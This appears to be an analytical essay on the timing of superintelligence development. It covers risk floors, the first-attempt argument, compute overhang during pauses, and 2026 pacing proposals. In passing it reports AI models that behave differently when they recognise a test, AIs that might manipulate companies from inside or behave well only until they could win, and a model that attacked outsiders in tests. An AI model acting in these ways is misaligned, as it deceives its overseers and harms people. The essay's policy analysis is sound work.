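In Bostrom's basic model and in Gan's, continued research can push the danger as close to zero as anyone likes. Suppose instead that there is a risk floor, f, which no amount of research removes. The probability that a launch goes wrong after t years is then

P = f + (p₀ − f)e^(−rt)

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces the part above the floor. The rest follows as in the steady-decline model, except that another year of research gains r(P − f) instead of rP. The best moment to launch, for people now alive, is when

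m₁ − m₀(1 − P) + r(P − f) = 0

with m₀ and m₁ again standing for death rates before and after a successful launch. Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁ + rf)/(m₀ + r)

Setting the two expressions for the risk equal gives the best wait:

t* = (1/r) ln[(p₀ − f)(m₀ + r)/(m₀(1 − f) − m₁)]

On the impersonal view, with a background risk of b a year, the corresponding results are P* = (b + rf)/(b + r) and t* = (1/r) ln[(p₀ − f)(b + r)/(b(1 − f))]. These formulas are a new extension of the models by Bostrom and Binder, which have no floor, and they reduce to those models when f is zero.

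The table starts from a 50 percent risk and assumes that each year of research removes 5 percent of the risk above the floor. For existing people the risk is extinction, and for civilisation it is any catastrophe that destroys its future.

| Risk floor | Best wait and risk at launch, existing people only | Their expected life | Best wait and risk at launch, future people included | Civilisation's chance of success |
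|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 years, 32 percent | 774 years | 64 years, 2 percent | 92 percent |
| 10 percent | 6.6 years, 39 percent | 736 years | 61 years, 12 percent | 83 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.3 years, 45 percent | 708 years | 58 years, 22 percent | 74 percent |
| 30 percent | none, 50 percent | 700 years | 53 years, 31 percent | 65 percent |

For people now alive, the case for waiting weakens quickly as the risk that research cannot remove rises. If that risk is 20 percent, the first year of research lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.5, while the yearly death rate stays the same. If it is above 27 percent, launching at once is best for them.

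On the impersonal view, a floor worsens the outcome much more than it shortens the wait. A 30 percent floor cuts the best wait only from 64 years to 53, because the background risk is so low that even small reductions in the risk from AI are worth waiting for. If the floor were 48 percent, leaving only two percentage points to remove, it would still be worth waiting about 14 years.

If the floor on the risk is high enough, the question becomes whether to launch at all, rather than when. For people now alive, Bostrom's now-or-never comparison puts that threshold at 97.1 percent. The impersonal formula never recommends stopping for good, but only because it assigns no value to a civilisation that continues without superintelligence. If that future is worth half as much as a successful launch, never launching is better when the floor is above 50 percent. Further delay is then useful only as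 a way of not building the system.

People may not notice a floor until very late. In two hypothetical worlds, the risk starts at 50 percent. The first has no floor, and research removes 3 percent of the remaining risk each year. In the second, research removes 5 percent a year of the risk above a floor of 20 percent. After one year the risk is 48.5 percent in both. After ten years it is 37 percent in the first and 38 percent in the second, a difference too small to detect when informed estimates of the risk differ by tens of points. After fifty years it is 11 percent in the first and 22 percent in the second. A long record of progress is therefore weak evidence that progress will continue.

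### Why the floor might be high

One argument that alignment is unsolvable in general starts from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. An AI is a computer program, so no test can sort all possible AIs into safe and unsafe ones.

The theorem is true, but it barely constrains the floor. Developers choose which programs to build, so they don't have to judge every possible one, and engineers regularly prove things about particular programs they designed with proof in mind. Even without a universal test, the floor could be 0.01 percent or 50 percent. The harder problem for anyone who hopes for a proof is that nobody can yet state precisely what property an aligned AI should have.

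Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more practical argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers usually make machines reliable by seeing how they fail and fixing the fault. That method doesn't work for an AI strong enough to take control, because a failure would leave nobody able to fix it. Engineers can practice beforehand only on systems too weak to take control. However long they prepare, their methods get their first real test on a system that could take control, and must work that time.

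Engineers sometimes succeed at first attempts. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first try, after Apollo 10 had rehearsed everything down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. But the Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing, whereas an AI that recognises a rehearsal may behave differently in it, as some current models appear to. The first-attempt argument is a good reason to think that delay cannot remove all the risk, but it doesn't show how much would remain. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster also depends on claims about how badly alignment methods carry over from weak systems to strong ones.

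Another part of the floor may come from competition. McAleese observes that a developer who wants an aligned superintelligence has to work out both how to build it and how to align it, while a careless developer only has to work out how to build it. He compares this with nuclear fusion, since hydrogen bombs date from the 1950s but fusion power stations still don't exist. Alignment research can reduce the extra work, but it can't make a rival do that work. If this is the main reason for a floor, then regulation and international agreements could lower it even though research could not.

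### Practising on weaker systems

The usual reply to the first-attempt argument is that superintelligence needn't arrive all at once. If developers had to stop at each level of capability, as Carlsmith proposes, the last step before a dangerous system would be small, and researchers would already have corrected many failures in slightly weaker systems.

How much smaller steps help depends on how risk grows with step size. Suppose that going straight from today's AI to superintelligence carries a 40 percent risk. If risk is proportional to step size, dividing the journey into ten equal steps leaves the total at 40 percent. If it grows with the square of step size, each step carries a risk of only 0.4 percent, and the total is about 4 percent. Researchers can also learn from each step before taking the next, which could lower the total further.

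Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that after one of the steps, however small, failure becomes permanent. This is right, but it matters much less if the systems just before and after that step are nearly alike, and the disagreement is about whether they would be. A system might behave well only while it had no chance of winning, in which case a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour. Nobody can check this directly before the step, although researchers could look for similar sudden changes in less capable systems.

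People could also avoid the most dangerous designs. Carlsmith discusses the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build powerful tools instead of AI that is at once general, autonomous and highly capable. If that worked, a high risk floor for autonomous superintelligence wouldn't apply to advanced AI as a whole. Carlsmith expects this approach to lose more of the benefits than its supporters hope. He sees tools as a useful interim stage, partly because a ban on the more dangerous kind of AI would be hard to maintain forever and permanently losing its benefits might itself be catastrophic.

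### How the cost of safety changes with capability

Safety researchers use "safety tax" to mean the share of effort that developers must spend on safety to stay out of danger. There is an argument that this tax rises and then falls as AI improves, and an eventual fall would make a high floor on risk less likely.

The tax may be low for systems about as intelligent as people. Such a system would struggle to build up independent power or run a secret research laboratory, because both take resources that others would notice. It could try to manipulate a company from inside, but the company could watch for this and would control the hardware. The tax may be low again for mature superintelligence, because by then researchers, with a great deal of help from AI, would have worked out the general theory. They could build a system that thinks safely by default instead of constantly supervising one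 that doesn't.

The tax would then be highest for systems moderately cleverer than people, because they could do enormous damage while the theory was still incomplete. By that stage, AI might also have automated research into stronger systems but not safety research, since a system's abilities are easier to score than its safety. If this is right, the main use of a delay is to lower the tax's peak. Developers could slow down at that stage, and governments could prepare beforehand to impose the tax on everyone. They could also direct AI towards safety research and cooperation before greater capability.

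This picture is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the risk time cannot remove is small. The low safety tax at the end helps only those who survive the middle, where the first-attempt problem is worst. The low tax at the start also looks less certain if Amodei is right about what a swarm of slightly stronger agents could do. The later fall in the tax depends on AI becoming good at judging questions that have no clear right answer, a skill automated researchers have so far lacked.

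### Waiting for cleverer people

Some advocates of a long delay don't expect today's researchers to make good use of it. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. In Carlsmith's summary, they think even the smartest people now alive aren't smart enough to solve alignment.

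This proposal assumes that the floor is high for present-day researchers and much lower for enhanced ones. If present-day researchers face the 30 percent floor from the table, and the first enhanced generation takes 25 years to raise and train, ordinary research meanwhile brings the risk down to about 36 percent. Suppose the enhanced researchers then face no floor and remove 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. If future people count, the best launch date is about 60 years away, only seven years later than without enhancement. Civilisation's chance of success rises from 65 percent to 93 percent.

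People now alive would be worse off under the same plan than with an immediate launch. The best launch date for them, once the enhanced researchers are at work, is 31 years away, and more than half of them would have died by then. They could expect to live about 545 years on average, rather than 700.

The gain also depends on why the risk has a floor. Greater intelligence would help if the problem is simply too hard for current people. It wouldn't overcome a mathematical impossibility or stop a careless rival, and enhanced researchers would still have to make a first attempt. They might be much better at predicting what an untested system would do, and better at recognising when they couldn't, but no such researchers exist, so this is only a hope. If they lowered the floor only from 30 percent to 20, civilisation's chance of success would be about 75 percent.

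Enhanced people might also be dangerous. The reviewer who questioned McAleese's straight line objected that he had listed cognitive enhancement among the things that could reduce the risk from AI without considering that enhanced people could have different values or subjugate everyone else. McAleese agreed that he should have said more about the downsides. Carlsmith similarly argues that the usual reason to expect a powerful AI to seek more power, that power is useful for almost any goal, applies to people too. In the example, the plan remains worthwhile on the impersonal view as long as the enhanced researchers add less than a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe of their own. If they only lower the floor to 20 percent, the limit is about 13 percent.

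Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods and use them to produce enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of human thought. He also considers whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain into a computer in enough detail to preserve the person's abilities and motives. Emulated researchers could run quickly and in large numbers, like AI ones. But he thinks the technology is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up its development, though slow biological experiments would still limit the pace.

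He therefore prefers to spend the time on making AIs safe enough to do the alignment work, which he thinks will be possible sooner. That choice also depends on the floor. If alignment is too hard for the best human minds, it may be too hard for a million copies of an AI that is as clever as they are, and people would have to rely on a cleverer AI before they knew how to align it. Human enhancement avoids that problem, but it would take decades and require some trust in people nobody has met. Carlsmith's plan is better if human-level AIs can solve alignment with enough time and labour, and nothing measured so far settles whether they can.

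## Compute and algorithms that accumulate during a pause

The timing formulas treat a delay as a period in which researchers make AI safer and nothing else changes. In a real pause, chip makers would keep improving their chips, and programmers would keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. When the pause ended, developers could use several years of these improvements at once, and their next model might be far stronger than anything safety researchers had studied. This unused potential, called the overhang, is one of the main objections to a pause, even among people who think AI is dangerous.

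### From a pause to a jump

The objection usually concerns a ban on large training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce the strongest models. Suppose that for three years nobody may train a model stronger than today's best. Companies still buy chips to run their existing models for customers, and researchers still test new training methods on small models. When the ban ends, a company has more and faster chips and needs less computation to reach any given level of capability. It could skip the models it would have built in the first two years and go straight to something like the one it would have built in the third.

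A jump in capability after a pause could make the later gamble worse than the one people postponed, because developers learn from each generation how the next might fail. The July incident exposed a fault in Mythos 5 while its mistakes were still survivable, and Anthropic's later models attacked outsiders far less often in similar tests. A company that skipped the middle generations would face several new faults at once, in a system that could do more harm with each. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that time is most useful to safety researchers just before dangerous systems arrive, and a jump removes that time.

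Suppose a year's worth of progress, taken in one step, carries a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, and that the risk grows with the square of the step. Three yearly steps carry a total risk of about 9 percent, while a single three-year jump after a pause carries 27 percent. Safety research would have to remove two thirds of that risk during the pause to break even. If it removed 5 percent of the risk each year, the jump would still carry a 23 percent risk, more than twice that of the yearly steps.

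A smaller jump adds much less risk. If developers recovered half of the lost progress at once and made the rest at the usual pace, the total risk without any safety research would be about 10 percent, hardly more than if nobody had paused. If risk is proportional to the size of a step, a jump adds no risk at all. The objection therefore depends on how large the jump would be and how sharply risk grows with its size.

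### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They compared models within Llama families, which Meta had trained by the same method at different sizes, to measure how capability rises with computing power alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. On their central estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

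If algorithms kept improving at that pace through a three-year pause, reaching a given level of capability would take 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times less computing power at the end than at the start. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would then take about 5 × 10²³. If algorithms improved at half the pace, by a factor of about 2.4 a year, the reduction would be about 15-fold.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on which Llama family one uses, and the plausible range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year, which would make the three-year saving 43-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, but it measures how quickly developers matched a capability that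 somebody had already reached. A critic replied that this estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had made up for weak methods with enormous amounts of computing power. The catch-up rate matters most for companies behind the leaders. Sixfold is the better guide to progress at the frontier, which determines the size of the leaders' own jump.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a ban on larger runs would have allowed them.

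Better algorithms weaken a ban on large training runs but also shrink the overhang it leaves. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. They estimate that with computing power held fixed, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year. If governments limited only the size of training runs, developers would put each new method into a model as soon as they had it, and capability would rise at a little over half its usual speed. After three years, models would have improved by 0.9 units, and about 0.75 units of progress would be held back until the ban ended. A ban on stronger models, however developers trained them, would stop capability from rising but could leave an overhang of the full 1.65 units.

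### Finding better methods without large runs

So far the algorithms have improved during the pause by assumption. In practice researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a strict enough pause would leave them with little. Whitfill and colleagues model the extreme case, in which experiments limit progress and the supply of researchers doesn't matter. Let A be the factor by which algorithms multiply the value of computing power, and E the computing power available for experiments. Algorithms improve at the rate

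dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, A grows in proportion to the growth rate of E, so halving the growth of computing power halves algorithmic progress as well.

A three-year freeze is too short for the long-run result to apply, but the equation still shows what would happen. The paper leaves β open, so this illustration assumes it is 1. With experiments held at a constant level, each halving of the computing power needed would then take twice as long as the one before. If algorithms were improving sixfold a year when the freeze began, they would improve 2.8-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold over all three, instead of 216-fold. If the pause also banned experiments, they would not improve at all.

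Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, capability rose with computing power at a similar and fairly constant rate, as they expected. This supports the part of the theory about training, but not the claim that experiments, rather than researchers, limit the search for new methods. When they include labour in an appendix, algorithms keep improving during a freeze as long as the workforce grows. AI systems could supply that workforce, because a pause would stop them becoming cleverer but a company with more chips could still run more of them.

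It is hard to tell from outside how much AI labour already helps AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an unusually close look at the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it showed. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

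Some improvements may also not show up in small experiments. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It replaced the older LSTM design in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows as models get larger, so researchers confined to small models might have underrated it. But until 2022, developers made a serious mistake in balancing a model's size against the amount of training text. Researchers at DeepMind found it by training more than 400 models, all much smaller than the largest of the day, so a ban on the largest runs would not have prevented the discovery.

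Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that a ban on large runs alone might even speed up the search, if companies moved the idle chips to experiments. AI Impacts doubts this, because the people and money that go into large runs don't seem easy to redirect to finding new ideas, and because companies would presumably have made that progress already if it had been available. Chips are easier to reassign than people, though, and in 2026 they seem to be scarcer. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause but not come close to stopping, unless the pause also covered experiments.

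### How fast chips improve

Chips improve more slowly than algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, or 3.3 times as much after three years. One participant in an online debate about overhang had guessed a factor of 64 over three years.

AI companies are now the biggest buyers of these chips, so a pause might slow chip development, though probably not much at first. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, when video games were still a major source of demand, found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.3 over a three-year pause. The gap between 2.3 and 3.3 roughly indicates how much the AI boom has added, though the two studies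 measure performance differently. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains partly to better manufacturing, which serves many industries, and partly to designs specific to AI.

Performance per dollar hasn't followed demand closely in recent years either. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, while AI companies were buying every chip they could get, and then roughly doubled in a year when Nvidia's next generation arrived. Chip makers plan their products years ahead, so a cut in research budgets would take time to affect new chips. A fall in demand could also make chips cheaper at first, because Nvidia now earns high margins on them.

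Investment has a much larger effect on the number of chips than on their quality. If a leading company's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow 64-fold in three years. Companies could justify some of this growth during a pause, since people would still want to use the existing models, but investors seem unlikely to pay for all of it while nobody could build better models.

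More chips would also let a company run more copies of its next system. A reader of AI Impacts' essay points out that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. The chips that trained it could have run more than a thousand copies, and a company with 64 times as many chips could run about 80,000. A pause might therefore end with a stronger system and many more copies of it, and there could be many more copies even if the system were no stronger than expected.

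### Catching up or starting again

The table combines the gains from chips and algorithms during a three-year pause on stronger models. This new calculation uses Ho and colleagues' scale to convert the extra computing power into years of normal progress.

| During the stop | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain | Normal progress available at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms keep their full pace | 64× | 216× | 13,800× | 2.9 years |
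| Companies spend the same on each run, algorithms keep full pace | 3.3× | 216× | 710× | 2.0 years |
| Same spending, algorithms at half pace | 3.3× | 15× | 49× | 1.2 years |
| Same spending, experiments frozen | 3.3× | 6.4× | 21× | 0.9 years |
| Chips at the 2006–2021 rate, no work on algorithms | 2.3× | 1× | 2.3× | 0.3 years |

In the top row, the pause gains almost no time, because the company could return to where it would have been. In the bottom row, the company has hardly any overhang and resumes development almost three years late. AI Impacts treats these as two simplified models of progress, in which developers either catch up to the old curve or resume at the old rate, and thinks the truth lies somewhere between them. If a ban stops training but leaves other research alone, the middle rows look most plausible, which means a jump of one to two years of progress.

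These figures are probably too high, because they assume a company could use all its new resources at once. AI Impacts points out that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year before. Engineers learn from each run how to keep thousands of chips working together and which methods still work at the new size. A pause would also interrupt several ways that AI progress leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue and talented staff, produce useful data and help with research. A company that had stopped for three years would have to rebuild some of this before completing the jump.

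If a company must work through these steps, safety researchers get some time with the intermediate models. The overhang does harm only if the company gets through the skipped levels much faster than it would have without a pause. People who expect the last stages of AI development to take only a year or two anyway have less reason to worry about the overhang, because it could not shorten those stages by much.

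If governments ended a pause by raising the limit a little at a time, developers would use up the overhang in small steps. AI Impacts therefore prefers limits that rise gradually, or safety checks on each large run, to a ceiling that expires on a fixed date. A war or a rival's success could still end a gradual scheme suddenly, and the longer the pause had lasted, the larger the jump would be.

The scope of the pause also matters. *We're Not Ready* favours a worldwide pause on all investment in and work on AI more capable than today's, but expresses less confidence that a partial pause would be good. A complete halt would leave the smallest overhang, because the research that adds to it would stop. It would also be much harder to bring about, and small experiments are harder to monitor than data centres. A partial pause, the policy most people think governments could agree on, is therefore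 also the most likely to end in a jump in capabilities.

### What happened in other technologies

If overhangs were a general feature of technology, a pause in a field such as aviation or shipbuilding should end with a leap back to the earlier trend. Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for such cases and found almost none. Land speed records came closest, but the rapid catch-up did not last, and few people had put much effort into those records.

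Readers of Heninger's work suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as a better example. From 1922 until 1936 the great powers limited the size of their battleship fleets, while engineers kept improving aircraft. The United States then entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built more than twenty fleet and light carriers in four years. The war explains most of what looked to America's opponents very much like a jump. As a writer on naval history told Heninger, a country fighting across the Pacific would have built a great many ships whatever the treaties had said. Heninger gave up on measuring the effect because some of the available figures for naval tonnage were wrong by a factor of ten.

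This search is only mildly reassuring. Few technologies have an ingredient like computing power, which other industries keep making cheaper even when the technology's developers pause. AI Impacts doubts that a really good comparison exists. The closest may be in AI's own past. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a neural network on two video game graphics cards and got a 15 percent error rate in a well-known image recognition contest, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. Nobody had banned neural networks, but few researchers had been using them at that scale while the games industry built the hardware that made them work.

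Algorithms have improved somewhat more smoothly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarizes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess programs and physics simulation. Better algorithms contributed between half as much and as much as better hardware, mostly through many small improvements. This suggests that algorithms would keep accumulating during a pause, though researchers in those fields worked without interruption and could test their ideas cheaply. Language models have also had at least one sudden improvement. Ho and colleagues find that the pace of progress nearly doubled in about April 2024, around the time developers learned to train models to reason at length. A discovery like that during a pause would go unused until the pause ended.

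### If the money goes away

By contrast, wolajacy (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that only Moore's law and rising investment push AI forward, and that investment depends on momentum. In this view, if governments stopped the industry, investors would sell and would be hard to win back. A pause would "probably" cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding like those of earlier decades, with only the slow improvement of chips driving progress.

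The fear of a collapse has some basis. According to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), optimism about AI was the main cause of the past year's stock market gains, so a pause would lower share prices well beyond the AI companies. But the argument gives too little weight to algorithms, which Kaplan considers the larger source of recent progress. Researchers would still know in 2030 what they knew in 2026. Most of the data centres would also remain, although chips wear out and become outdated within several years. After a crash, a developer could buy used hardware cheaply, which would make it easier to start again than after earlier AI winters, when no system had yet found a large paying market.

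If wolajacy is right, there will be little overhang, because the collapse of investment that prevents a restart also prevents chips and algorithms from piling up. It would therefore be a mistake to count both dangers at full strength against the same pause. Which danger is more likely depends mostly on what investors expect. A one-year pause with clear conditions for ending it might hardly interrupt their spending, but they would probably leave if the ban were indefinite.

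An AI winter that extended the delay by ten years would matter far more on the person-affecting view than on the impersonal one. But wolajacy fears that people would never build superintelligence, and considers this worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A pause could lead to that outcome, though a drop in funding is weak evidence that it will happen, since AI has recovered from every winter so far.

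### Following the old schedule with spare chips

Growing computing power can also make a pause more useful, as long as developers don't go faster after it than they would have gone before. Gan shows this with what he calls the replay identity. Suppose that a company's computing power K grows at a constant rate G, and that it normally gives a share x₀ of it to research on stronger AI. If it starts τ months late, then u months after starting it has e^(Gτ) times as much computing power as it would have had at the same stage. It can cut the research share by that factor and still do the same research:

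x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

In his example, the company has four times as much computing power after a year, so one eighth of it does the work that one half would have done at the start. The company reaches every level of capability exactly a year late, and three eighths of its computing power is free for something else.

The safety gain depends on what the company does with that spare computing power. The following figures are new calculations using Gan's equations. They assume that the risk would be 75 percent at full speed, and that the company instead pauses for a year as soon as it has an Automated Coder and moves its research computing power into safety.

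| After the pause | Time from restart to the end of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Company returns to using half of its computing power for research | 11 months | 20 percent |
| Company follows the old schedule and gives spare power to customers | 18 months | 15 percent |
| Company follows the old schedule and gives spare power to safety | 18 months | 5 percent |

The top row shows an overhang. The company makes up nearly seven of the twelve months it lost and crosses the more dangerous upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. It still does far better than with no pause, because Gan assumes that safety research is very productive and that the hazard of each step doesn't depend on how fast the company advances. If rapid steps are more dangerous in themselves, the top figure should be higher. In the bottom row, by contrast, the company uses the growth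 in computing power to cut the remaining risk by two thirds.

Gan's own version of the policy goes further by having the company put all of its computing power into safety for the first year, then replay the old schedule while still putting everything it can spare into safety. Even if research is only 69 percent as productive as he assumes, the risk ends at 8 percent. Customers get no service until takeoff ends, 30 months after the pause began, so they lose all of the value they would have had in the first two years and 13 percent over five. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the company can shorten the initial learning period to as little as seven and a half months, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

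The replay fails if computing power stops growing, as it would if investors left. If computing power grew by 49 percent a year instead of fourfold, the company would need a third of its supply to begin the replay and, after about 13 months, all of it to keep to the old schedule. Chips and money must therefore keep arriving during the pause, but this also makes an overhang large if companies can use them without limit.

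A regulator would also have to choose the right thing to limit. A cap on computing power would fail if programmers improved their algorithms during the pause, because a company that gave research one eighth of its computing power would then go faster than the old schedule. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A commenter from METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought this much better than limiting computing power, because efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write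 code. A company could stay within a limit on loss throughout the replay and still get ahead of the old schedule.

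## How much time can be had and what happens meanwhile

In the timing formulas, people can wait as long as they like. A real company can wait only until a rival overtakes it, and a government can hold back its own companies only as long as it is willing to see foreign ones catch up. The plans Amodei proposed in the autumn of 2026 would provide far less time than the years or decades the formulas often recommend.

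### What the 2026 proposals would buy

In September Amodei asked companies to pace AI development rather than halt it. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Amodei also wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as possible.

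Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait and has put off its next pretraining run (the first stage of training a new model) by at least six weeks. Amodei would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, for a length of time that would depend on how officials judged each model.

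Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time Amodei's measures would buy.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | |

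A waiting period slows a company's progress only slightly, because its researchers keep working with the previous model and lose just the extra speed the new one would have given them. In Gan's example, a company finishes one year late if it does its research with models 21 months out of date. Delaying a pretraining run slows it even less, since the company can keep looking for better methods in the meantime.

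These figures are medians from very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. The first row is generous because it assumes the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even at Gan's optimistic rate of learning, five months of ordinary safety research removes about 35 percent of the later danger, four weeks removes about 8 percent, and three days removes less than 1 percent.

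### A rival's deadline

Gan treats the lead over a rival as a deadline. He uses an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its nearest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Recent models fit the estimated lead. In the comments on Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a reader notes that an American model first passed the Epoch AI capability index score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October, in April. Abu Baker concludes that the United States could slow down for a month without risking its lead, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to agree.

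Very safe development would take much longer than a month. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to stay ahead of the rival. In his example, getting the final system under a ceiling of 0.0492 a month takes at least 17.2 months of safety work, because the danger must be halved 5.8 times and each halving takes about 2.9 months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed and the rival needs a year to catch up, so the company has 30 months. If safety research is only a fraction *a* as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum becomes 17.2/*a* months, which fits into 30 months only if *a* is at least 0.57. If productivity is lower, no policy can keep both promises. This means a month of research at the company's usual effort has to remove at least 4.8 percent of the later danger, compared with the 8.3 percent that Gan assumes.

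The next table applies his formula to other deadlines. Only the third row is his.

| Delay the company can afford | Time available | Lowest productivity that could keep both promises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0.95 of Gan's figure |
| 6 months | 24 months | 0.72 |
| 1 year | 30 months | 0.57 |
| 3 years | 54 months | 0.32 |
| 10 years | 138 months | 0.12 |

Even these minimums are optimistic, because they assume the company spends all its computing power on safety throughout yet still builds the system. The policy Gan constructs, in which the company learns for a year and then follows its old schedule, needs 0.69. He doesn't know whether some other policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

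The ceiling in the example is also loose. A hazard of 0.0492 a month lasting a year would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. A ceiling ten times lower would require another 3.3 halvings, for a total of 27 months. The company could then meet a one-year deadline only if research were at least 0.90 times as productive as Gan assumes. If research is a twentieth as productive, which is roughly what McAleese's guess implies, even the loose ceiling would take nearly thirty years to reach.

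No regulator can rule out a productivity below 0.57 today, so a government that promises both a pause of fixed length and a cap on how dangerous AI becomes has to decide which promise it would break. If it fixes the length, it knows when the pause will end but not how dangerous AI will be by then. If it caps the danger, the delay could last any length of time.

### Waiting alone

A company that is ahead can slow down on its own. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends this as the fallback if governments can't agree on a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would race to build a lead, two to six months in Alexander's examples, and stop on the brink of superintelligence. They would then use their most advanced systems for alignment research and release the result just before a less careful rival caught up. Alexander opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which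 asks companies to stop even if everyone else carries on.

Alexander's timing depends on whether it is safe to keep a nearly finished system for several months. It is fairly safe in Bostrom's model and extremely dangerous in Gan's. Bostrom also likes this kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

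Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that building a lead in order to slow down later amounts to racing. Every company can believe that it is the careful one and should therefore go faster. If they all go faster, the most capable AI arrives sooner and no company has much of a lead. This is a good argument against speeding up to gain a lead, but a much weaker one against a company that already has a lead and uses it to slow down.

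Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes an option between the two positions. A company stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't stop as well. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. The weakness, which Irving acknowledges, is that the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are following, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Such a pause gains little time if it fails, and is most valuable as an offer that might lead to a longer one.

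### Agreeing to wait

Carlsmith thinks the race between the United States and China may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other will. People often compare it instead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your own country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

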